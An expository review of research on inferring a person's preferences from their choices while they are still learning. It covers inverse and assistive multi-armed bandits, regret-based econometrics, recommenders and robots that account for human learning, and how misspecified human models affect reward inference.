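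$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\mu - \mu| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n]}},\; 1\right)$$

where 𝔼 means the expected value. More precisely, for any set of options with average rewards between 0.25 and 0.75, there is another set that differs only slightly in the reward of this one option, and every method must have at least this much error on one of the two. The two sets produce such similar experiences that the learner would struggle to tell them apart. The bound would still hold if the observer saw all the rewards, since a handful of noisy experiences can't determine an average precisely for anyone.

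An observer learns less from an efficient learner, because the best learning algorithms try a poor option only about log T times in T choices. The lower limit on the error in the observer's estimate therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T). Halving it requires quadrupling log T, which means going from a thousand choices to a trillion. The limit is low, at about 0.024 for an option tried seven times, so a useful estimate may still be possible, but watching an efficient learner for longer won't make it much better.

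For the two learning rules above, the observer's error comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so seeing only the choices is nearly as good as seeing the rewards. The observer's estimate also improves as the learner's regret rises, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. A learner who chooses the inferior option more often gives the observer more evidence about it. In simulations with two options, the squared error of the estimate fell roughly in proportion as regret rose.

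But exploration helps an observer only if it depends on what the learner experiences. Suppose someone with 1,000 choices ahead picks at random for the first 100 and then sticks with whichever option had the best average. Their final choice shows which option they think is best, but not how much worse the others are, because they would have explored for 100 rounds either way. Guo and colleagues use this case to show that no method can estimate rewards from every low-regret learner.

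Guo and colleagues' method also requires the observer to know the learner's rule. Even for an efficient learner, an estimate based on a generic formula for how often the learner tries each option doesn't get more accurate with time. An observer who knows the type of rule but not the size of its uncertainty margins can still work out the relative sizes of the shortfalls, for example that one option is twice as far below the best as another. Guo and colleagues leave open the case of learners who choose at random, which they note people are known to do.

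### When the observer knows only that the person improves

Nobody knows exactly how a real person learns, so a weaker assumption would be more useful. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero, and they call such a person a no-regret learner. Their example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most.

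An observer can find this person's best option simply by recommending whatever the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's first guess loses at most 1 point, and each later recommendation loses what the person's previous choice lost. If the person loses 30 points over 1,000 choices while learning, the observer therefore loses at most 31. As the person's average loss approaches zero, so does the observer's.

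An observer may be unable to learn the rewards themselves. Suppose a person faces the window on the first day and never moves. Both layouts might be worth 0.5 to them, or the window might be worth 1 and the wall 0. The person behaves identically and has zero regret in both cases. An observer that guesses the first set of rewards will be wrong by 0.5 for each layout if the second is true, and any compromise will be wrong in at least one of the two cases, however long the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this example to any number of options to prove that no method can guarantee that its average error in estimating the rewards will fall.

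This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, whose learners had to test the wall before settling on the window. The assumption of vanishing regret also covers people who were lucky on the first day and never explored, and the observer has no shortfall to measure in their case.

Even the first result relies on the optimistic assumption that the person's average regret eventually reaches zero. Many people in the shopping game with imaginary fruits stopped exploring before they had found every fruit worth buying. Someone who stops too early keeps losing the same amount on every choice, so their average regret never reaches zero. An observer that copies their latest choice will keep making the same mistake.

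### Bidders whose values the researchers knew

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) tested, with real people in auctions, the idea of inferring preferences from low regret. It used advertisers' bids for advertising space to try to infer how much they value a click. It assumed only that bidders learn in some way that keeps their regret low, whereas economists usually assume that each bidder is already responding as well as possible to the others.

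In an auction, the observer can infer more than which option is best, because it can calculate what any other bid would have won and cost. The same reasoning works for a simple purchase. Suppose a café sells coffee for £3, and someone buys it on eight days out of ten. If coffee is worth £4 to them, they missed out on £1 of value on each of the two days they went without, a total regret of £2. If it is worth £2.75, they overpaid by 25p on each of the eight days, which also adds up to £2. An observer that assumes a total regret of at most £2 can therefore conclude that coffee is worth between £2.75 and £4 to this person. If it allows a regret of up to £4, the range widens to between £2.50 and £5.

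*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes this widening for auctions in general and suggests using the value with the least regret if the observer needs a single estimate, which is £3 in the café. Some observers cannot calculate what other bids would have brought, and someone watching a person at their desk is closer to that position. The approach then works only if the learner explores enough and the observer knows how likely the learner was to try each bid.

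Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people, assigning each a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. Groups of five bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Half the players had to work out their own value from their payoffs. The researchers then used the second half of the auctions to find the value that would have given each player the least regret. These estimates were at least as accurate as those from the standard methods, even though the players never settled into stable bids.

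But the accuracy depended heavily on the player's value. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%. A player with a low value does best by accepting a poor advertising slot, and Nisan and Noti suspect that these players found losing frustrating and kept overbidding. All the methods made large errors for them. Values were assigned at random, so the errors came from the position people were in, and an observer that assumes low regret will misjudge people in some positions more than in others.

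### A learner who never stops making mistakes

The second kind of person that Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider follows the Boltzmann rule, but with estimated rewards instead of true ones. The estimates improve with experience, but β stays fixed, so this person never stops choosing inferior options some of the time. If two layouts differ by 1 and β = 1, they will eventually choose the worse one 27% of the time, losing an average of 0.27 a day. They are therefore not a no-regret learner, and an observer can infer their preferences because they keep making mistakes.

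The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option so far, treats these shares as Boltzmann probabilities, and solves for the rewards. Since choices depend only on differences between rewards, the method fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. Let e be the largest error in any option's estimated reward at step t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_t e_t \le \frac{2}{\beta}\sum_t \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(2K(T-1)/\delta\big)}{t-1}} \;+\; \sum_t \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

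The sums start once the person has tried all K options. The first term of the bound arises because a finite number of choices gives only a rough estimate of each option's share. The second comes from the person's early mistakes, which stay in the counts. The function f(t) bounds the total error in the person's own estimates up to step t. If that total grows no faster than √t, and κ does not shrink, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many choices roughly halve it.

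However, κ, the smallest share of choices that any option gets, either so far or in the long run, shrinks quickly as β rises. The error in the shares is multiplied by 2/(βκ). With two layouts that differ by 1, this factor is in the long run about 7 at β = 1, 14 at β = 3 and 4,400 at β = 10. The preferences of a person who chooses carefully are therefore nearly as hard to infer as those of a no-regret learner. The observer also has to know β, which is not constant in human behaviour.

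Abdel Sadek and colleagues list one question about this learner as open, namely whether an observer can guarantee a small loss when it recommends the option it thinks is best. Their bound on the rewards seems to answer part of it already. Let a* be the truly best option, â the one with the highest estimated reward, R* the true rewards and R the estimates. The loss from recommending â is

$$R^*(a^*) - R^*(\hat a) = \big[R^*(a^*) - R(a^*)\big] + \big[R(a^*) - R(\hat a)\big] + \big[R(\hat a) - R^*(\hat a)\big]$$

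The first and last brackets are each at most e, the largest error in the estimates. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because â has the highest estimate. So the loss is at most 2e. For example, if every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the option the observer recommends is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The total loss over time is at most twice the bound above, plus 1 point for each step before the person has tried everything. The average loss therefore falls towards zero whenever the bound on the average reward error does.

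It is still an open question whether a better guarantee exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture one that grows with β√(KT) and does not involve κ. The dependence on κ looks avoidable, at least for recommendations, because the option with the highest estimate is always the one the person has chosen most often. An observer can identify that option without precise figures for rare choices or even the value of β.

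### What the person currently believes

An observer may want to know what the person thinks of the options now, even if the person is wrong. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, distinguish the reward function a decision-maker should pursue from the one they appear to pursue given their beliefs at the time. They developed methods to infer how these beliefs change and applied them to decisions about which patients receive donated livers. Policymakers could use these methods to check whether a new guideline has changed what doctors pay attention to.

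Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that without further information, these beliefs are the only reward-related quantities an observer can learn from someone's choices. They study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs and their uncertainty. In their main model, the probability of choosing option a is

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - k}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

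where μ is the learner's current estimate of the option's average reward, σ is their uncertainty about it, and v is a fixed S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The threshold k takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer that knows the probabilities can run v backwards. It does not need to know k, because k cancels when it subtracts one option's estimate from another's. And it can calculate σ from the number of times the learner has tried each option, provided it knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are.

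Suppose a person has tried the window nine times and the wall three times. If their initial uncertainty and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, their uncertainty is now 0.32 for the window and 0.5 for the wall. If they have an 80% chance of choosing the window, and v is the cumulative normal curve, they must believe that the window is better by 0.69. This holds even if the wall is better and they have been unlucky with it.

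The calculation becomes unreliable once the person's behaviour settles. With the same uncertainties, suppose the observer overestimates the chance that the person chooses the wall by one percentage point. If the true chance is 20%, this error changes the estimate of the believed difference only from 0.69 to 0.66, but if the true chance is 0.1%, it changes the estimate from 2.52 to 1.87. The curve v is nearly flat at its ends, so very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour there. If the person never chooses the wall while the observer is watching, the observer estimates the chance as zero and the believed difference as infinite.

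Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the person picks something other than their most frequent choice and both options had at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. These rounds stop occurring as the person settles. The researchers' main measure of error divides the total error in the usable rounds by the number of all rounds, so it falls partly because there is less to estimate. In their simulations, the average error within the usable rounds levelled off instead of falling to zero.

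The observer also has to estimate how likely each choice was, which a single choice doesn't show. One solution is to watch a learner who updates their beliefs only after a long batch of choices, and count how often they choose each option within the batch. With four options and 40 batches of 500 choices, every estimated probability is guaranteed to be within about 9 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. But people update after almost every experience, and typical laboratory tasks are much shorter than one such batch. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates continually. The errors generally shrank as the learner settled, but this method has no guarantee. The learners in all of these tests were algorithms.

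## How an assistant can help a person who is still learning

An observer learns only from the options a person happens to try, but an assistant can influence which options the person tries. In each round of the assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan and colleagues introduced alongside the inverse bandit problem, the person proposes an option based on what they have learned from the options tried so far. The assistant sees the proposal and decides which option the person gets. The person then experiences that option and its reward. The assistant never sees the reward, so it can judge how good the option was only from what the person proposes next.

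If someone asks for their desk to face the window, the assistant can turn it to the wall instead. The person then learns what a day facing the wall is like, and the assistant sees whether they ask for the wall the next day. Their shared goal is to keep the person's total regret low.

### Copying the most frequent proposal

A person who knows their tastes is easy to help. Suppose they propose the best option more often than any other and make each proposal independently, as in the Boltzmann model. The assistant can simply carry out whichever option they have proposed most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then never exceeds

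$$\sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

where μ* and f* are the best option's average reward and its share of the proposals, μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for another option, and the sum covers every option except the best. If two layouts differ by 1 and β = 1, the shares are 73% and 27%, and the limit is about 9. Without help, this person would lose 0.27 a day and pass that total in about 33 days.

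A learner in a bandit problem has to keep testing options that might turn out to be better, and on some problems even the best algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Helping a learner is at least as hard as learning directly, since the assistant knows no more about the rewards than the person who experiences them.

The copying strategy can fail badly with a learner. Suppose the person knows that the window gives them a good day 50% of the time. The wall would give them a good day 70% of the time, but they have never sat there. They ask for the wall and have a bad day, so their average for the wall is now 0, and from then on they ask for the window. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest proposal, it chooses the window from the second day on. Neither of them learns anything more about the wall, and the person misses an average of one good day in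 every five days they keep the desk. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in has a real chance of happening to a greedy learner, meaning someone who always proposes the option with the best record.

A greedy learner would have got stuck even without the assistant, but copying can also trap someone who would have escaped alone. Without the assistant, a person who picks a layout at random on 10% of days would try the wall again about once every 20 days and eventually correct their first impression. The assistant mistakes those requests for slips and keeps the desk at the window, so the person doesn't get to try the wall again.

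The assistant can fix this by scheduling some exploration. For example, it could choose the window on days 1, 9, 25 and so on (the odd square numbers), and the wall on days 4, 16, 36 and so on (the even ones). On all other days, it carries out the most frequent proposal. By day 10,000, it has imposed each layout 50 times, which together takes only 1% of the days. The person's averages for both layouts keep getting more accurate, so the person comes to propose the better one most often, and those proposals eventually outnumber the early mistakes. The average regret per day therefore approaches zero. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule works for anyone who proposes the option with the best record more often than any other.

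That condition is weaker than knowing one's tastes, but people may not meet it. Someone wouldn't meet it if they chose mostly by their latest experience, as in the rule that Kasenberg and colleagues found for drifting rewards. Suppose a day at the wall is worth 10 to them 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, while a day at the window is always worth 2. The wall is worth more on average (3 versus 2), but 70% of the time their latest day there was worth nothing, so they usually ask for the window. An assistant that copies them between scheduled tests will settle on the window, and they will get an average of one point a day less than they would at the wall.

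### Proposals that reveal the reward

A person who learns badly alone can be the easiest to help. One example is someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift, keeping the same option after a good result and switching after a bad one. If one layout gives them a good day 80% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, they spend three-quarters of their days at the better layout. They have good days 70% of the time, compared with 80% if they always used the better layout, and they never improve.

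With an assistant, the same rule becomes an advantage, because each request shows whether the last day was good. The assistant can record that outcome, ignore the request, and use the best bandit algorithm to choose the next layout. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and assistant together can achieve regret as low as that of the best learner that sees the rewards directly. The person's rule doesn't have to be sensible, since someone who asked for the window after every good day and the wall after every bad one, wherever they had been sitting, would reveal just as much.

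The proof requires rewards with only two levels. If a day could be worth anything from 0 to 10, the assistant could not tell from a request to stay or move how good the day was. Win-stay-lose-shift was also not the best fit for anyone in the bandit data described earlier, so the result is more useful for showing what makes a person easy to help than for predicting how well an assistant would do.

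What matters is how much the proposals reveal about which option is best. Mutual information measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the assistant picks a wrong option at step t with probability at most f, and there are N options, then

$$I(j^*;\, h_1, \dots, h_t) \;\ge\; (1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

Here j* is the best option and h₁ to hₜ are the proposals so far. To pick the best of 16 options 95% of the time, the assistant needs proposals that carry at least 2.8 bits of information about j*. The bound is loose when there are few options, and with two it imposes no requirement because the right-hand side is never positive.

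An assistant can't learn more about the best option from a person's proposals than the person has learned from experience. If the assistant always carries out its current best guess, it may therefore miss evidence, because the person never gets to try the alternatives. Chan and colleagues point out that such an assistant cannot achieve the logarithmic regret of the best learners.

### Simulated learners and the wrong assistant

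Chan and colleagues tested how well assistance works over a short period of 50 rounds, using the simulated people from their inverse bandit tests, who were the five kinds of learner and the person who already knew their tastes. Each of the four options again gave a reward of 1 or 0, and someone who always chose the best option would get a total reward of 40 on average.

The assistant was a neural network that received as input each proposal and the option it had chosen the round before. The researchers trained a separate network for each kind of person by having it play thousands of games and adjusting it to earn more reward. They could use the rewards in training because they had generated them, but the network never received them as input.

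All four learners with room for improvement did better with an assistant trained for them. With assistance, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best unassisted rule. Learners whose first five proposals carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (r = −0.82). Learners who followed a less random version of the same rule were generally easier to help, because a random proposal gives the assistant little information about what the person has experienced.

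Chan and colleagues then paired every assistant with every kind of person. The table shows how much reward each assistant added or took away over the 50 rounds, compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the person chose | Assistant trained for epsilon-greedy | For win-stay-lose-shift | For Thompson sampling | For upper credible limit | For Gittins index | For known tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
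| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knew their tastes | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

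An assistant that assumed people already knew their tastes left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than no help at all. The epsilon-greedy learner lost 3.95 with it, about a tenth of the possible reward, but gained 2.13 with an assistant that assumed the right kind of learning. Every assistant that assumed the wrong kind of learning also harmed this learner.

The assistant trained for epsilon-greedy learners was the safest. It helped all four suboptimal learners and the person who knew their tastes. It harmed only the Gittins learner, who was already close to optimal and did worse with every assistant. The assistant trained for Gittins learners lowered the reward of everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner, so an assistant trained for very capable learners may be a poor choice for most people.

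All of these tests used simulated learners, and Chan and colleagues list the absence of real people among the main limitations. Real people also seem to repeat choices out of habit and judge an option by what else is on offer, which the simulated learners did not do. Habit would be especially troublesome, because the person would keep proposing an option regardless of how the last day went. Epsilon-greedy is therefore a reasonable first guess for a designer, but nobody knows whether it would be as safe with people.

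### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. It can learn from the person's choices only by giving up its own turn, so the trained networks' behaviour shows when training favoured watching over picking. When the person was still learning their tastes, the assistant first picked each option about equally often so the person could get a good idea of each. It then let the person choose for a while, and picked what seemed to be their favourite for the remaining rounds. When the person already knew their tastes, the assistant let them choose from the start.

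An assistant could help a person choose a desk layout by rotating through the options for two weeks, letting the person choose for a few days, and then keeping the apparent favourite. The rotation comes first because the person's choices are weak evidence of which layout suits them until they have tried each one.

Assistance lowered the regret of epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners both in this version and when the person and the assistant took turns. But win-stay-lose-shift became much less attractive, because the assistant can no longer read a proposal and then override it, so the person uses up an actual round each time they switch after a bad result.

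### People who dislike risk

All the simulated people so far at least judged their rewards accurately. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, dropped that assumption. Their simulated person feels losses twice as strongly as gains and is less sensitive to differences between large amounts than between small ones. A gain of 9 feels like 3, and a loss of 4 feels like −4. This person would refuse a coin toss between winning 9 and losing 4, even though it is worth 2.5 on average. This person also gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

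The assistant in this version sees which kind of outcome occurred, such as "finished early" or "sore back", but not how much the person values it. It looks for values that would lead someone with this bias to make the choices the person has made so far. It then removes the bias from those values and picks the option with the highest average value.

Koller and colleagues compared the biased person alone, the person with the assistant, and an unbiased upper-confidence-bound learner over 300 rounds of choosing between two options.

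| | Biased person alone | Person with assistant | Unbiased learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option better on average | 81.98 | 84.12 | 100.44 |
| Safe option better on average | 161.41 | 159.18 | 155.94 |

The assistant closed only about 12% of the gap between the person and an unbiased learner when the risky option was better, and the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, the assistant made the person slightly but significantly worse off, because the person's caution had already been leading them to choose correctly. These results are weak, given that the assistant had exact information about the form and strength of the bias.

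It also matters whether the bias is a mistake. If someone overestimates the chance of a bad day at the wall, correcting the error helps them. But if bad days feel twice as bad to them as good days feel good, the "biased" values are their actual preferences, and an assistant that removes the bias will choose more bad days than they want. The person's choices could look the same in both cases.

### Assistants that can only recommend

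In many settings, an assistant should not be able to override the person. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) raises this objection to the assistive bandit, giving medical decisions as an example. Most recommender systems have less power than the assistive bandit because the user can ignore them.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one option at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. The user estimates each option's value as a range: the average of their past experiences with it, plus or minus a margin of uncertainty. They reject an option only if the top of its range is below the bottom of another option's range. The system therefore learns little from an acceptance, because a new user will accept almost anything. It learns more from a rejection, but an inexperienced user may reject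 a good option after a few unlucky tries.

The researchers' method therefore starts by building the user's experience. The system cycles through the options, recommending each one until the user rejects it. Once the user has accepted enough recommendations, the system treats their rejections as reliable. It then repeatedly recommends the remaining option with the fewest acceptances, permanently dropping any the user rejects, until only one is left.

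With four options and a user whose margins follow the standard upper-confidence-bound formula, the proof requires 160 acceptances in the first stage to limit the chance of ending with the wrong option to 5%, 800 to limit it to 1%, and 8,000 to limit it to 0.1%. Going from 5% to 0.1% therefore takes 50 times as much data, while a system that saw the rewards would need only about twice as much. Yao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth when users behave this way.

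The system can also hold back the user's learning. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the user picks one of two recommended items, using estimates based on what they have consumed before. If the system starts with a slight bias towards comedies, the user learns mostly about comedies. They may then turn down a documentary they would have loved, which leads the system to offer fewer documentaries.

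The paper gives an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is larger for users who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds when γ is close to 0, and sixteen times as many when γ is 0.25. At 0.5, the bound no longer guarantees that average regret falls. So the system can still learn from a slow learner, but not from one whose estimates never settle on the truth. The researchers tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

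### Suggestions to real learners

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had 52 people play a game of 30 pulls on six slot machines, each paying between 0 and 4 points. Before each pull, the person named a machine, saw which one an artificial agent suggested, and then chose freely. Everyone played with several agents. These agents used the payouts of earlier pulls, which the assistant in the assistive bandit cannot see.

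Agents that did better alone did not always help people more. An agent that followed the upper-confidence-bound rule had a regret of 23 points alone, and one that gradually reduced its uncertainty bonus to zero by the last pull had a regret of 22. But people paired with the second agent lost 6 points less on average than people paired with the first. A third agent, which was epsilon-greedy, had a regret of 36 points alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the upper-confidence-bound agent.

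After seeing a suggestion, people switched to the suggested machine on only about 4% of pulls, or roughly once a game, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the best agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than two with its help. A designer who measured only immediate acceptance would have concluded that the suggestions had almost no effect.

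The right helper may also depend on how someone explores. Pandya and colleagues sorted participants into 21 who explored widely and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the agent whose bonus faded, compared with 16% in the second. For the epsilon-greedy agent, the figures were 7% and 39%. But the researchers sorted people by eye, and the second group's average regret was about the same with either agent, so this is only a hint that assistants should match a person's style of exploring.

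People also have to put up with options they might not like. *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* reports an experiment in which over 600 people saw recommendations with varying amounts of exploration mixed in. Mixing in some exploration had little effect on their short-term satisfaction. The exploration was meant to teach the system about the items, but an assistant could use the same approach to let a person sample unfamiliar things.

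### Robots that plan around a person's learning

Robotics research has gone further in modelling how real people learn. Chan and colleagues had to choose a learning rule for their simulated people. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead trained a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs change after each new observation. Beliefs can't be observed directly, so they fitted the network to make the person's recorded actions as likely as possible given its predicted beliefs. This assumes that people act almost optimally on what they believe at the time. The robot then plans its actions taking into account how each will change the person's beliefs.

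In one experiment, people steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to reach four points on a table, but the arm had a consistent bias in one direction. Twelve people provided the data for the network, and another ten used the arm both with and without a robot that taught them about the bias. The teaching robot blended its own commands with the person's. Early on, it exaggerated the bias so that the person would notice it sooner.

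People gave commands that were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot (p = 0.001). But they did not feel they had performed better or understood the robot better, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. An assistant that relied on people's reports would have missed the improvement.

Tian and colleagues studied preferences only in simulation. In one case, a person wants to move a robot arm straight towards a cup, while the robot's plan is to come down from above, which is more likely to produce a good grasp. A robot that accounted for the person's ability to learn pushed harder at first, and the person came to prefer the better approach and needed less help later. A robot that assumed the preference was fixed pushed too weakly to change it, kept clashing with the person, and eventually just followed their commands.

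The robot could do this because it knew how its own arm moves and which grasps tend to fail. It does not know whether someone will enjoy facing a wall, so it can't teach people their tastes the way it can teach them about a biased motor. It can only arrange for them to try things and then watch what they ask for.

Modeling everything a person does as learning is also risky. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person is shortsighted, for instance, the network will infer beliefs they don't have from their actions, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways. Their network also modeled an average learner, since it combined data from all twelve people.

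Other robotics studies also suggest that help can speed up the learning of skills. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that guidance improved novices' robot teaching by 79% on the skills they had practised and 64% on others, and that the improvement lasted. But skills, like arm movements, have a standard of success that the designer can measure.

In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed listeners for six weeks as they used a tool for exploring new genres. The listeners' top tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen to explore. The listeners may have discovered music they would always have liked, or grown to like it through repeated listening. An assistant that arranges experiences could produce either result.

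None of these experiments tests the full assistive bandit, in which people learn their own tastes and the assistant sees only what they ask for. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants read comics and their ratings serve as the rewards. To come closer to the full problem, researchers could hide those ratings from an assistant, let each person propose what to read next, and randomly assign some people an assistant that models learning and others one that assumes people already know their tastes. Comparing both groups with people who had no assistant would show whether the losses in the table also occur with real readers.

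### Repeated games with changing preferences

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who are both learning how to work together. In each round of their game, the person knows exactly what they prefer, though this may change from one round to the next. The person acts, the assistant responds without knowing the preference, and both then see the reward. For example, someone might want a bright room for reading in one round and a dark one for a film in the next, and the assistant has to learn which actions go with which preference.

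They compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed code would have earned. A code specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. If the best code would have averaged 0.9 a round, the pair will eventually average at least about 0.57.

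The guarantee stops at 63% because finding a better code can take too much computation. Suppose a person can press one of three buttons, and the assistant knows 50 ways to set up the room, each suited to some of the person's moods. They must choose three set-ups that together suit as many moods as possible. This is a well-known hard problem called maximum coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

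In the main method, the person works out a good joint plan from past preferences, follows their own half of it, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant adapts to whatever the person is doing. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% level is roughly proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on sequences of actions that signal a new plan, halving it takes only four times as many. The assistant needs to know very little about the game, but the person has to run a demanding algorithm. The guarantee therefore shows what a pair could achieve, but it is of little use for predicting how well they would do if the person chose actions in the ordinary way.

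The proof also does not cover a person who is still learning their tastes. Replacing the person's preferences with their current beliefs would not help, because the proof requires a sequence of preferences that is fixed before the game begins, and the person's beliefs depend on which layouts they have tried. The reward also depends on what the person actually enjoys, rather than on what they believe they enjoy.

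Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this last requirement matters. Suppose the person wants tea, coffee or water, and can press one of two buttons to tell the assistant which. The assistant can get a drink right more than half the time only if it usually takes one of the buttons to mean that drink. Two buttons can cover only two drinks this way, so the assistant gets a third right at most half the time. If the person's preference depends on the earlier rounds, so that they always want whichever drink this is, the pair succeed in at most half the rounds on average. A fixed code that ignored the least common drink would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. However long they play, the pair therefore do worse than that code by an average of at least one round in six.

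With more options, the pair can fall short even of the 63% benchmark. If there are ten drinks and nine buttons, the best fixed code is right at least 90% of the time. The benchmark is 63% of that, or about 57%, but the pair succeed at most half the time.

The proof assumes the worst possible kind of response, but real preferences need not behave that way. A person who comes to like whatever they were last given would be easy to serve. Someone who tires of each drink as soon as the assistant learns to bring it would be much closer to the proof's worst case.

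## What a wrong model of the person costs

Assistants that assumed settled tastes left most simulated learners worse off than they would have been without help. But every model of a person is wrong to some degree. Researchers can improve assistants step by step by studying people if the inferred rewards become more accurate as the model improves. But if a tiny error can ruin the inference, a better model may be no safer than a crude one.

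Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that either can happen, depending on the kind of error. Their observer watches what a person does and picks the rewards that make those actions most likely under its human model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's real probability and its probability under the model. An exact model has D = 0. If a person with β = 1 picks the better of two desk layouts 73% of the time, but the observer assumes β = 3 and expects 95%, D is 0.27.

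### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

The pessimistic theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how high to set an adjustable desk. Suppose an observer sees one setting, 120 cm, and wants to know whether the person likes to stand or sit. Under the observer's model, the probability per centimetre at that height is 0.04 for someone who likes to stand and 0.005 for someone who likes to sit, so the setting is eight times as likely if the person likes to stand.

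Now suppose that sitters are a hundred times more likely than the model predicts to stop within a window a hundredth of a millimetre wide around 120 cm. Only one in 2,000 of their settings falls in that window, so the model is almost exact, with D at about 0.002. But for a setting inside the window, sitting is in fact the better explanation by more than twelve to one.

Hong and colleagues prove that quirks like this can exist for any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observations. However small a limit they set on the model's error, there is a possible person who falls within it but whose rewards the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. The observed actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take. Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the proof places the quirks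 exactly where the observations fell.

### When a better model guarantees a better inference

The optimistic theorem limits the distance between the inferred rewards, θ̃, and the true ones, θ*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here D is an average over the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply the model's fit to the data worsens away from the best-fitting rewards. Suppose there is unlimited data and the true rewards are a distance d from the best-fitting ones. The true rewards then fit worse by at least cd²/2. Even a perfect description of the person's behaviour would fit only D better than the true rewards do under the model, so cd²/2 cannot exceed D.

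In the desk example, if the observer knows that the layouts differ by at most 1, c is about 0.41 and the theorem limits the error to 1.16. The actual error is 0.67, because the observer infers a difference of 0.33 instead of 1. The theorem limits the squared error, so researchers have to cut D to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the error.

The theorem requires the probability of each action to be "strongly log-concave" in the rewards. This rules out cases where raising a reward makes an action less likely and raising it further makes the action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail even in simple problems. They describe a small grid where moving up is the best first step if the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it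 is between 4 and 6.

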